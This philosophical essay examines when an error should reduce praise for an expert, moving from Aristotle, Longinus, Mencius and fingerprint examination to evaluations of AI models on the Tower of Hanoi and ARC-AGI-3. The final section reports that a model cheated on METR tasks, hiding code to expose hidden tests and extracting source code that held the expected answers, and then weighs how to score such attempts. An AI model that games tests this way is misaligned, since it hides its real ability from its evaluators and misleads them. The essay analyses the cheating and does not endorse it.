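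In some common positions, stronger players blundered about as often as weaker ones, and in a few, which the researchers call *skill-anomalous*, they blundered more. Gambling does not explain these blunders in the examples given, because the player could force a win and the worst possible result was a draw, so a bad move had nothing to gain. Anderson and colleagues offer no explanation, but stronger players may have learned a rule that works in most similar positions and fails in these. Reason would call this misapplying a good rule.

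In a skill-anomalous position, stronger players blunder more often than weaker ones, so a blunder is slight evidence that the player is among the stronger. Senior cardiologists may likewise misread some tracings more often than residents do. The hospital could check whether the cardiologist's tracing is one of these by giving it to readers with different amounts of training. If it is, her error would not suggest that she knows less than her senior colleagues, but it would be worth asking what senior cardiologists had learned that misled them.

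## What becomes of the praise

Suppose the cardiologist's colleagues show the tracing she misread to other readers and find that senior cardiologists often misread it too. They conclude that she knows as much about heart rhythms as they had thought. They still have to decide whether to praise her as before, which depends on what they were praising: a single piece of work, her record, her understanding of the subject, or her as a person. The same error can count against one of these but not another.

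### What the error counts against

An error always counts against the piece of work that contains it, but it does not make any other piece of work worse. If a doctor misreads a tracing, the reading is wrong whatever caused the mistake, although her colleagues might still praise her reasoning if the tracing was misleading. If she correctly explained a baffling tracing to a resident last month, that explanation is as good as it was then.

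Her record consists of readings like this one, so an error changes it by a definite amount. If she had read 990 of 999 tracings correctly, this misreading lowers her accuracy from 99.1 per cent to 99.0. Anyone who admired her record before should admire it almost as much now.

Her understanding is different, because an error may reveal a gap that was already there or may reveal nothing. In an example from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, someone who drinks bad water may not know that all heavy water is bad, or may know this but not realise that the water in front of him is heavy. Similarly, the cardiologist may have been wrong about stable patients in general or only about this tracing.

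Praise for a person is usually praise for qualities such as care, honesty or courage. An error counts against these qualities if it came from a lack of them, or if the person shows a lack of them afterwards. A careful doctor who learned a false rule from a good teacher, for example, is still careful.

### Errors inside an art and outside it

Whether an error counts against someone's skill also depends on what the skill is. In chapter 25 of the *Poetics*, Aristotle answers critics who had found mistakes in Homer and other poets, and divides a poet's errors into two kinds. If the poet meant to describe something correctly but lacked the power to express it, the fault is in his art. If he described a galloping horse with both right legs thrown forward because he thought horses move like that, or got a point of medicine wrong, the error is not in the essentials of poetry. Aristotle says an artist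 who doesn't know that a female deer has no horns is less at fault than one who produces an unrecognisable picture of a deer.

The text of this passage is uncertain. In the translation in *The Complete Aristotle*, where the editor had to supply some of the words, the poet goes wrong either through "want of capacity" or through a wrong choice of what to represent. But the main idea is clear enough. We praise the poet for his skill as a poet, and a mistake about horses reflects on his knowledge of horses instead.

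The same false sentence can therefore count against different people in different ways. If a character in a tragedy recommends the wrong treatment for a fever, the poet has made a medical error, but his poetry is about as good as it was. A doctor who put the same sentence in a textbook would have failed at what readers wanted from her. And if the cardiologist misremembers who invented the electrocardiogram, she has made an error about cardiology, but she still reads tracings just as well.

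Aristotle considers an impossibility in a poem a fault, but he says the poet can justify it if it makes the effect more astounding. He mentions the scene in the *Iliad* in which Achilles chases Hector around Troy. The whole Greek army stands by because Achilles shakes his head to keep them from throwing their spears. It is hard to imagine an army behaving like that, but the chase is more exciting for it. Aristotle says this justification fails if the poet could have achieved the effect just as well without the impossibility.

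Aristotle also warns that the critic may be wrong. Some readers found it strange that Telemachus, the son of Odysseus, visits Sparta in the *Odyssey* without meeting his grandfather Icarius, whom they took to be a Spartan. The people of Cephallenia said that the grandfather came from their island and had a different name, and if they were right, Homer made no mistake. Even the horse may be less of an error than Aristotle supposed, since some horses pace, moving both legs on one side together.

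An expert could abuse this division to protect her reputation by redefining her skill after an error so that the error falls outside it. The cardiologist might say that her skill is in reading rhythms and that choosing verapamil was a matter of pharmacology. But her colleagues had praised her partly for knowing what would change a rhythm, so choosing drugs was part of the skill they praised.

### Great writers with faults

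An artist may keep their reputation despite an error inside the art if the rest of the work is good enough. Longinus argues this in *On the Sublime* (trans. W. H. Fyfe, 1927), a treatise on great writing, probably from the first century AD. The author's real name is unknown. He was replying to the critic Cecilius, who had ranked the orator Lysias above Plato because Lysias never makes a mistake and Plato makes many.

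Longinus argues that greatness with a few flaws is better than faultless mediocrity. Apollonius made no mistakes in his epic about the Argonauts, but Longinus thinks anyone would rather be Homer. He grants that Ion of Chios wrote polished tragedies and that Sophocles sometimes falls flat, but says nobody sensible would exchange *Oedipus* for everything Ion wrote. He also ranks Demosthenes above Hypereides, even though Hypereides has more merits as an orator. He compares Hypereides to an all-round athlete who comes second in every event, whereas Demosthenes cannot tell a joke but at his best overwhelms every rival.

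One of his reasons is that all the faults in Homer, Demosthenes, Plato and the other great writers, taken together, would not amount to a ten-thousandth part of the excellence in their works. He thinks people lose sight of this because they remember faults better than beauties. The cardiologist's colleagues may have the same difficulty, since everybody in the hospital remembers the man whose blood pressure collapsed and few remember the patients she diagnosed correctly.

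Weighing faults against merits works well for poems, because a reader who meets a dull passage in Homer also gets the rest of Homer. In medicine, the good and the harm often go to different people. The injured man gains nothing from the hundreds of tracings she read correctly for other patients. Her record may therefore justify the hospital in keeping her, but it does not make up for his injury.

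His other reason is that mediocre writers avoid error by never attempting anything difficult, while great writers risk it because of their greatness. This resembles the explanation that Pauling's triple helix resulted from the boldness that had led him to the alpha helix, and it has the same limit. Longinus calls Homer's faults "careless oversights" and attributes them to the heedlessness of genius, but an oversight is not a risk taken for the sake of something better. Homer could presumably have corrected many of these faults without making the *Iliad* any less ambitious, just as Pauling could have checked the charges on his phosphate groups.

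Longinus admits that the faults offend his taste, and he recommends that art, which prevents errors, should assist natural greatness. He also recognises that his argument does not apply to every kind of work. Someone had objected that a faulty colossal statue is no better than the *Spearman* of Polycleitus, famous for its exact proportions. Longinus answers that we expect a statue to resemble a man but look for something more than human in literature. Reading a heart tracing is closer to making the statue, because the patient wants the right diagnosis and brilliance elsewhere would be no substitute for it.

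### The Duke of Zhou's brother

The Chinese philosopher Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, had to defend a good man whose error a courtier wanted to exploit. The story is in *Gong Sun Chou II*, a chapter of the *Mencius*. The king of Qi had conquered the neighbouring state of Yan, its people had revolted, and the king felt ashamed to face Mencius. The courtier, Chen Jia, offered to help by bringing up the Duke of Zhou, a sage and regent who had lived some seven hundred years earlier. The duke had appointed his brother Guan Shu to oversee a conquered people, and Guan Shu had joined them in a rebellion.

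Chen Jia's argument is a dilemma:

1. Either the duke knew that his brother would rebel or he did not.
2. If he knew and appointed him anyway, he was not humane.
3. If he did not know, he was not wise.
4. So even the Duke of Zhou was not completely humane and wise.

Chen Jia adds that nobody could then expect more of the king.

When Chen Jia puts the case to Mencius, Mencius says the duke did not know that Guan Shu would rebel. Chen Jia asks whether, in that case, even a sage makes mistakes. Mencius answers that the duke was the younger brother and Guan Shu the elder, so the duke's error was surely fitting. He accepts that the duke erred but seems to deny that the error shows a lack of wisdom. A younger brother ought to trust his elder brother unless he has reason not to. If the duke had suspected Guan Shu without evidence, he might have prevented the rebellion, but he would have been a worse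 brother.

Mencius gives a more general version of this defence in another chapter, *Wan Zhang I*. The minister Zi Chan told his pond-keeper to put a live fish in the pond. The man cooked and ate it, then described how it had swum happily away. Zi Chan was delighted, and the pond-keeper asked how anyone could call Zi Chan wise. Mencius replies that a good man can be deceived by what seems as it ought to be, but not by what is contrary to right principle. Fish do swim away when put in a pond, so believing the story didn't show that Zi Chan was foolish.

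The defence is sound up to a point, because wisdom cannot require someone to see through every plausible lie. But Mencius applies it too broadly. He uses the story of the fish to explain why the sage Shun believed his brother Xiang's show of affection, although the same chapter says that Xiang had made it his daily business to try to kill Shun. By then, an affectionate visit should have looked suspicious. The duke's case is also difficult, because he was choosing a governor as well as trusting a brother, and a ruler may have to ask questions about a candidate that a brother would be ashamed to ask.

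Mencius then says that good men in the past corrected their errors. Everybody saw the errors, as they would an eclipse, and looked up to the men again once the errors were corrected. Rulers of his day persist in their errors and make excuses for them. Mencius has noticed the weakness in Chen Jia's plan. If a sage can err, the king's error does not prove that he is a bad ruler, but it is no evidence that he resembles a sage. The king could have resembled the duke by admitting his error and changing his policy, but he sent someone to explain the error away.

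Correcting an error can preserve or even increase praise for someone as a person. The cardiologist who tells the patient what went wrong and warns her colleagues about verapamil shows an honesty that they may not have known she had. But the correction cannot preserve or increase praise for her expertise. A doctor who admitted every error but kept making as many would deserve praise for honesty, and patients would still be wise to choose another doctor.

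### Erring on purpose

Mencius assumes that an error is worse if the person foresaw it. For skills, the opposite seems true. In Plato's *Lesser Hippias* (also called *Hippias Minor*), Socrates asks who is the better runner, someone who runs slowly on purpose or someone who cannot help it. Hippias, a travelling teacher, chooses the one who does it on purpose. He gives the same answer about wrestlers who fall, archers who miss and doctors who harm the body.

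Socrates also argues from arithmetic. Hippias can instantly say what three times seven hundred is, so he can also lie about it whenever he likes. An ignorant man who wants to lie may say the right number by accident, so only someone who knows the answer can be sure of getting it wrong.

A person who guesses at 20 true-or-false questions has about one chance in a million of getting them all wrong. Someone who does get them all wrong probably knows the subject and is misleading us. But a false belief can also make a person wrong every time, like the boy who always wrote down the digit he should have carried. A long run of wrong answers is good evidence that something systematic is producing them, but we need to know the person's intentions before we can attribute them to knowledge.

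The example of the runner needs a similar qualification. Almost anyone can run slowly on purpose, so even a deliberately slow race is no evidence that the runner is fast. Hippias prefers the deliberately slow runner because he assumes that she could have run faster. If an expert fails and then says she meant to, we have to learn from her other performances whether she could have succeeded.

Socrates then asks about justice. If justice is a power or a kind of knowledge, then the more powerful and knowledgeable soul is the more just. The reasoning about runners implies that this soul is also the one that does wrong on purpose. So whoever does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", is the good man. Hippias cannot accept this, and Socrates says he cannot either.

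The "if" in the conclusion may resolve the difficulty. According to *The Sage and the Sophist*, O'Brien takes it as an allusion to Socrates' view elsewhere that nobody does wrong willingly. The conclusion would then describe somebody who does not exist. Stefou, in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, similarly argues that the dialogue is consistent with that view, since the just man refuses to act unjustly because he has no wish to.

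Aristotle's answer does not depend on this view. He accepts what Socrates says about skills but rejects its extension to character. In a skill, someone who errs willingly is preferable to someone who errs unwillingly, but he is worse when it comes to the virtues and practical wisdom, which is the ability to deliberate well about how to live. This seems to be because Aristotle distinguishes making from acting. A shoemaker makes something separate from his activity, so he can have all the skill needed to make a good shoe and still choose to make a bad one. When somebody acts well, the good action is itself the goal. Somebody who knowingly chooses a bad action is therefore already aiming at the wrong thing, and aiming at the right things is part of practical wisdom.

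Suppose the cardiologist had recognised the ventricular rhythm and given verapamil to injure the man. Her action would then give no reason to doubt her understanding of heart rhythms, but nobody would still praise her as a person. If she instead wrote the wrong diagnosis on a tracing to see whether her students would object, she would lose neither kind of praise. A deliberate error can therefore leave praise for a skill intact, but its effect on praise for the person depends on the intention.

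### Credit for a success

To see what praise an error takes away, we also need to know how the expert earned it. Success alone does not earn praise. In *Extending Credit*, Ward (2023) imagines closing his eyes, shooting an arrow in a random direction and hitting the bullseye. He would deserve no credit, because the hit was too lucky. Philosophers call a success *creditworthy* if it is non-accidental in the way that praise requires.

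Ernest Sosa's account of this is the best known. He assesses a performance in three respects. An archer's shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows her skill, and *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Suppose she aims perfectly, but one gust blows the arrow off course and a second blows it back. The arrow then hits the target because of the second gust. Sosa treats beliefs in the same way, so knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Ward holds a related view, that a success earns credit if it manifests the virtues that belong to the activity. He denies that these virtues are simply reliable tendencies to succeed.

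On an account like this, an error can undermine the credit given for successes that nobody had questioned. Suppose the cardiologist believes that stable patients cannot have ventricular tachycardia, and she sees 100 stable patients with broad, fast rhythms, of whom 80 have it. She diagnoses a supraventricular rhythm in all 100. She is right about 20, and before anyone knew about her false belief, those 20 diagnoses looked like examples of her skill. They were accurate but not apt, because she would have said the same whatever the tracing showed. Once her colleagues discover the belief, they should stop praising those diagnoses.

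If exhaustion caused the error instead, she still deserves credit for her earlier successes. She was using her knowledge when she achieved them, and her failure to use it on one night does not change that.

### The double standard

Sosa's account explains what it takes to deserve credit for a success, but it does not settle how to treat failures. A cardiologist's admirer may be tempted to supplement it by crediting her ability whenever she reads a tracing correctly and blaming circumstances whenever she misreads one. If he does this in every case, she can never lose his praise, and he would have praised a bad cardiologist just as much. A rival could do the reverse, calling every success luck and every failure a sign of what she is really like, and evidence could not change his mind either.

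The admirer could reply that proving a hard theorem is strong evidence of ability, while failing to prove one is only weak evidence against it, because many things have to go right in a proof and a single mistake can ruin it. But how far we may favour successes over failures depends on how easily people succeed by luck. The reply holds for hard theorems because hardly anyone proves one by accident. It is much less true of a choice between two diagnoses, where someone who cannot read the tracing at all may still guess correctly.

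He might also appeal to Kern, who holds that a capacity by itself explains its successes, while explaining a failure requires mentioning unfavourable circumstances. But even if Kern is right about capacities, her theory applies to the cardiologist only if the cardiologist has the capacity. The cardiologist's colleagues would still have to find out whether she has it from her successes and failures, and they would need a way of judging both that did not assume the answer.

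### What an excuse must meet

Some excuses are true, so we should not reject them all. A good excuse should be supported by evidence other than the failure itself, and it should not explain away the person's successes equally well.

The condition about evidence rules out excuses that people infer from the error alone. If the only reason to think the cardiologist was distracted is that she misread the tracing, saying she was distracted adds nothing to saying she misread it. A rota showing that she had worked for twenty hours would be independent evidence, as would the opinion of a technician who noticed interference on the recording before he learned how the case turned out.

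Suppose a trainee reads 100 tracings and gets 65 right. A friend points out that 40 of them were so unclear that even the best reader could only have guessed. The trainee got 20 of those right and 20 wrong, and the friend proposes to ignore the 20 errors, which raises the score to 65 out of 80, or 81 per cent. But if nobody could do better than guess, the 20 correct readings were guesses too. We should leave out all 40, which gives the trainee 45 right out of 60, or 75 per cent. The excuse is still good, but it raises the score by less than the friend proposed.

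This condition rules out excuses that imply the person didn't control the result, because then they didn't control their good results either. Tiredness can still be an excuse, even if the person was also tired when they succeeded. An exhausted cardiologist still reads most tracings correctly, and when she does, her knowledge explains why. Tiredness makes her task harder without making it a matter of luck, so her successes when exhausted may even deserve extra credit.

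### A method with no errors

Fingerprint examiners long defended their work with an excuse of this kind. An examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known finger and judges whether the same finger made both. A second examiner then checks the conclusion. In 1999 an FBI examiner told a federal court in Philadelphia that the method had an error rate of zero, and that any errors came from practitioners.

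Five years later, the FBI made a famous mistake. In March 2004, bombs on trains in Madrid killed 191 people, and the Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. A computer search gave the FBI 20 possible matches, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners agreed that the print on the bag was his. The Spanish police reported in April that they did not think it matched, but the FBI arrested him in May. An independent examiner appointed by the court agreed with the FBI. The Spanish police then identified the print as that of an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free after two weeks in custody.

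The FBI first blamed the quality of the digital image. A panel of experts it convened rejected this explanation and attributed the mistake to human error rather than to the method. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (US Department of Justice, Office of the Inspector General, 2006) found that the two men's prints were unusually similar. Once the examiners had noticed this, Mayfield's print led them to expect further features in the Madrid print, and they began to see features that were not there. They also explained away differences that should have made them doubt the match.

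These findings give the excuse some support in Mayfield's case. The Spanish police had doubted the match before anyone knew whose print it was, so there was evidence of bad work independent of the final result. But the claim of a zero error rate covers every case, so it requires that examiners departed from the method every time they reached a wrong conclusion, even when nobody found out.

For some methods, we can check such a claim. Long multiplication always gives the right product if we follow the steps, and anyone can look through a pupil's working and find the line where he departed from them. American fingerprint examiners have no comparable list of steps. They do not require a fixed number of matching features, and a trained person judges when the similarities are enough. If the only sign that an examiner departed from the method is that her conclusion was false, then the method is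 unerring only by definition, as Thrasymachus's ruler is.

Simon Cole argued in *More Than Zero* (2005) that separating the method's errors from the practitioners' errors makes no sense when the method consists of practitioners' judgements. A court needs to know how often the conclusions are wrong. Cole collected 22 known cases of mistaken identification and argued that they were probably a small part of the total, since many had come to light only by chance. The claim that the errors belong only to the practitioners also fails the condition about successes. Practitioners made the correct identifications too, so if the mistakes are theirs and not the method's, the successes are as well, and the method deserves no praise for them.

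Measuring the examiners' errors was a better defence of them than denying the errors. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match for about 0.1 per cent of the pairs from different fingers and wrongly ruled one out for 7.5 per cent of the pairs from the same finger. There were six false matches, and no two examiners made the same one, so a second examiner working independently would have caught them. In Mayfield's case, the examiners who checked the match already knew the first examiner's conclusion.

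In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (2016) concluded that fingerprint comparison is a valid method but has a substantial rate of false matches, probably higher than many jurors expect. Allowing for chance, the council calculated that the rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on the 2011 study, or 1 in 18 based on another study by the Miami-Dade police.

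The Miami-Dade study found 42 false matches among 995 definite conclusions. It reported that 35 of these appeared to be clerical errors, in which the examiner had judged correctly but written down the wrong answer, though it could not confirm this. Leaving those out would lower the observed rate from about 1 in 24 to about 1 in 137. The advisers gave the lower figure too, but said that it was wrong to exclude errors after seeing the results. Some of the 35 may well have been clerical errors. But an examiner can also write down the right answer by accident, so anyone who removes clerical errors from the wrong answers should look for them among the right answers too.

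## Machine failures that may belong to the test

Some of the fingerprint examiners in the Miami-Dade study may have judged correctly but written down the wrong answer. Tests of machines can go wrong similarly, because a machine must also answer in a form the tester accepts, sometimes without things it normally relies on. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that anyone comparing people with machines must separate what a system can do from what a test lets it show. He borrows the linguists' distinction between competence and performance, and says researchers seldom apply it when a machine fails.

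### Infants, chimpanzees and image classifiers

Psychologists who study infants already allow for failures that may come from the test. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. So researchers had infants watch puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, which suggests that they expected unsupported things to fall.

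A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts cannot make the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar. Since he failed even though he didn't have to speak, Firestone thinks we can be more confident that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

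He applies the same reasoning to programs that label pictures. A change too small for anyone to see can make such a program label a cat as a dog. The human eye never picks up these changes, so the comparison was unequal, though some researchers concluded from it that the programs process images in an utterly different way from people. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several programs and looked for changes that would still fool them. The changes that worked made the cat look rather like a dog to people too, at least when they saw it only briefly.

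We can also test people under the machine's restrictions. One program had to choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why it labelled a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". In an experiment by Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone, people who had to choose from labels on that list agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

Firestone also describes a failure that the test does not seem to explain. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks on drawings of abstract shapes. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching or whether one enclosed the other, but they did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. The networks had the same two possible answers as people, and the researchers had ruled out blurred vision as the cause. Firestone concludes that these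 networks really did lack something, although the finding applies only to one family of networks from before 2020.

### What can hide a language model's competence

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and chatbots are built around such models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024; final version 2026) extends Firestone's argument to language models. Researchers often warn that a model may pass a test without the competence being tested, like a student who cheats, but they much less often consider that it may fail despite having that competence, like a student who panics.

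Millière and Rathkopf regard this one-sidedness as a sign of *anthropocentric bias*, or judging models by human standards without good reason. One form, *auxiliary oversight*, is assuming that a model that fails a test of some competence always lacks that competence. Another, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is assuming that a model's method cannot be general if it differs from ours. A model that adds by an unfamiliar method may still be competent at addition if the method works for any numbers, but a model that looks up memorised sums is not.

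A model can fail a test because of an *auxiliary factor*, which is anything in the test or the model, other than the competence being tested, that can cause failure. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds.

Some tasks demand more than the ability they are meant to test. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. They asked a model which of two sentences was better, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and they also checked which sentence the model treated as more probable. Models often did better on the second test. A model that fails only when asked may therefore follow the rule but be poor at answering questions about grammar, as a young child might be.

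A tester can easily overlook such a demand when asking a model to count letters. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter *r* in "strawberry". The software first cuts text into fragments called *tokens*, which here might be "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model doesn't receive the word as ten letters. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) compare the error to a limit of perception and say that it supports no strong conclusion about the model's cognitive capacities.

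This excuse is plausible but needs checking. Someone who only hears the word "strawberry" does not receive the letters either, yet she can count them because she knows the spelling. If a model can spell the word on request, it also has the information it needs, so the fragments can't be the whole explanation. A tester could put spaces between the letters so that the model receives each one separately. If it then counts correctly, the fragments probably caused the error.

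A model normally does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so it may fail at a problem with many steps if it has to answer at once, but succeed if it can write out the steps first. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat an internal stage of processing as many times as the researchers choose before it answers. In one example, somebody putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to say what was too big. Given the same question, the same model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

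The remaining kind is interference, in which one process inside the model disrupts another. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add as we do on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. The network first memorised the sums in its training examples and later developed a general method. For a while it had both, and the memorised answers kept it from doing well on new sums. The Welsh bus driver who took a double-decker under a low bridge had a somewhat similar problem, because a habit got in the way of something he knew.

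### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known recent argument about such excuses concerns *reasoning models*, language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested them on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never go on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The other puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

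We can work out how long a Tower of Hanoi solution has to be. To move *n* disks, we first move the *n* − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then move the largest, then put the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves:

M(*n*) = 2 × M(*n* − 1) + 1

One disk takes one move, so two take 3, three take 7, and in general *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from it, and o3-mini at two levels of reasoning effort. They analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. Every model's accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then fell to nearly zero. Around the same point, the models' reasoning started to get shorter, although they generally had plenty of tokens left. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on such models' reasoning.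 When the prompt included the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle, the models still failed at about the same sizes.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen is plainly right that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the researchers had marked models down for failing to solve them. But this flaw doesn't explain all the failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

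Lawsen's other main argument is that models cannot write out the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions. At about ten tokens a move, the lists of moves alone would have these lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at ten a move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model can list the moves for thirteen disks or more, so a failure with fifteen disks is no evidence about their reasoning. But most of the models collapsed before nine disks, when the list takes only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models stopped because they treated the answer as too long, even though it would have fitted within the limit. In one rerun of the puzzle, a model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

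That explains only some of the failures. A model that merely stops early leaves a list with no wrong moves, but Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error after about 100 moves with ten disks, and before the fiftieth move with twelve.

Occasional slips could account for much of the collapse. If a model follows the right method but has a 1 per cent chance of a wrong move each time, it will solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, about 73 per cent of the time. Its chance falls to about 8 per cent with eight disks and about 1 in 29,000 with ten. So accuracy can fall almost to zero without the method breaking down at any particular size. But if slips were equally likely at every move, the first error should come at about the same place however many disks there are. The earlier error with twelve disks suggests that something else was going wrong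 as well.

Lawsen also asked models to write a short computer program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, instead of listing the moves directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm statistical result.

A program of this kind shows that a model can produce the method, a standard exercise in programming courses, but not that it can carry the method out for hundreds of moves. Shojaee and colleagues had found that supplying the method made no difference, so the models probably weren't held back by lacking it. The two results are compatible if the models had the method but couldn't follow it reliably over a long stretch. Whether we say they could solve the puzzle depends on whether we mean producing the method or carrying it out. If a clerk could explain how to make 255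 entries but couldn't make them reliably by hand, we wouldn't hire her to do it, but we wouldn't say she failed to understand the job either.

The models in the original test were all current in early 2025, and later models have solved puzzles that look considerably harder. Success on different puzzles does not prove that a later model could list 255 moves without an error, but it is a good reason not to treat the collapse as a permanent limit of reasoning models.

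### Two scores on the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder set of puzzles, made up of simple video games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the model's best score as 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A *harness* is the software that passes messages between a model and whatever it is working on. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

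The harness affected scores far more than the model's reasoning effort did. Across the six levels of reasoning effort ARC Prize tried, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent under the Standard harness and were all at least 96.7 per cent under the Provider Adapter. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best run with the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already tested this explanation on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games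 rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

The developer ran this experiment itself and had an interest in the outcome, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the same conclusion. The experiment is also evidence that the adapter alone does not explain the 99.9 per cent. If keeping the reasoning were enough to solve the games, GPT-5.6 Sol should have solved nearly all of them too. The change seems to have removed an obstacle for Astra without supplying the answers.

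The 62.7 per cent figure isn't necessarily a mistake. ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple conditions and lets the model decide what to write down. Keeping good notes is an ability, and Astra did worse when it had to depend on that ability. Note-keeping is an extra demand if the aim is to find out whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game, but it is part of the test if the aim is to find out how well Astra picks out what it will need later.

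van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the choice as one about the unit of analysis. A capacity that is missing from a model on its own may appear in the system made up of the model and its harness. They compare the harness's stored records to a notebook that a person regularly consults, which some philosophers count as part of the person's thinking. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, likewise advises people who describe what a model can do to specify the software around it and the tools it had. If a company sells the model and the harness together, a customer should probably care most about how they perform together.

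Whichever unit we choose, we have to keep to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the test with 99.9 per cent. Many reports compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own earlier coverage made the same comparison. With the standard harness, Sol scores 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7. That is still a very large improvement, but the comparison people repeated gave only the new model the help of a non-standard harness.

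### Scoring a model that cheats

The harness affects what the model has to work with. In another test from 2026, the difficulty was deciding what to count as a success. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*. A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours.

When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests its final answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

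The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a whole day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far longer than any task the model tried.

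A smaller invented example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks. It solves 40 honestly, fails 20 honestly and cheats on the other 40. Its success rate is 40 per cent if we count cheating as failure, 80 per cent if we count it as success, and 67 per cent (40 of 60) if we leave out the tasks it cheated on.

We can't tell from any of these percentages how many tasks the model would have solved if it had never cheated. That number could be between 40, if it would have failed every task it cheated on, and 80, if it would have solved them all. Leaving out the cheating is fair only if the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. If it cheats mostly when a task is too hard for it, we would mainly be leaving out tasks it would have failed. In METR's data, leaving out the cheating also left no results for several of the most informative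 long tasks.

The bug is a flaw in the test, but the model is responsible for exploiting it. Doing so takes some skill, though not the skill METR wanted to measure. So when a model cheats on a task, the result is neither a success nor ordinary evidence that the model couldn't do the work. A tester would learn more by fixing the bug and giving the model the same task again. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, and a tester can change the wording too.

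For the time being, METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol by the general trend and by results OpenAI had shared from other tests. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models in programming and research. OpenAI had to approve the post before METR could publish it, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

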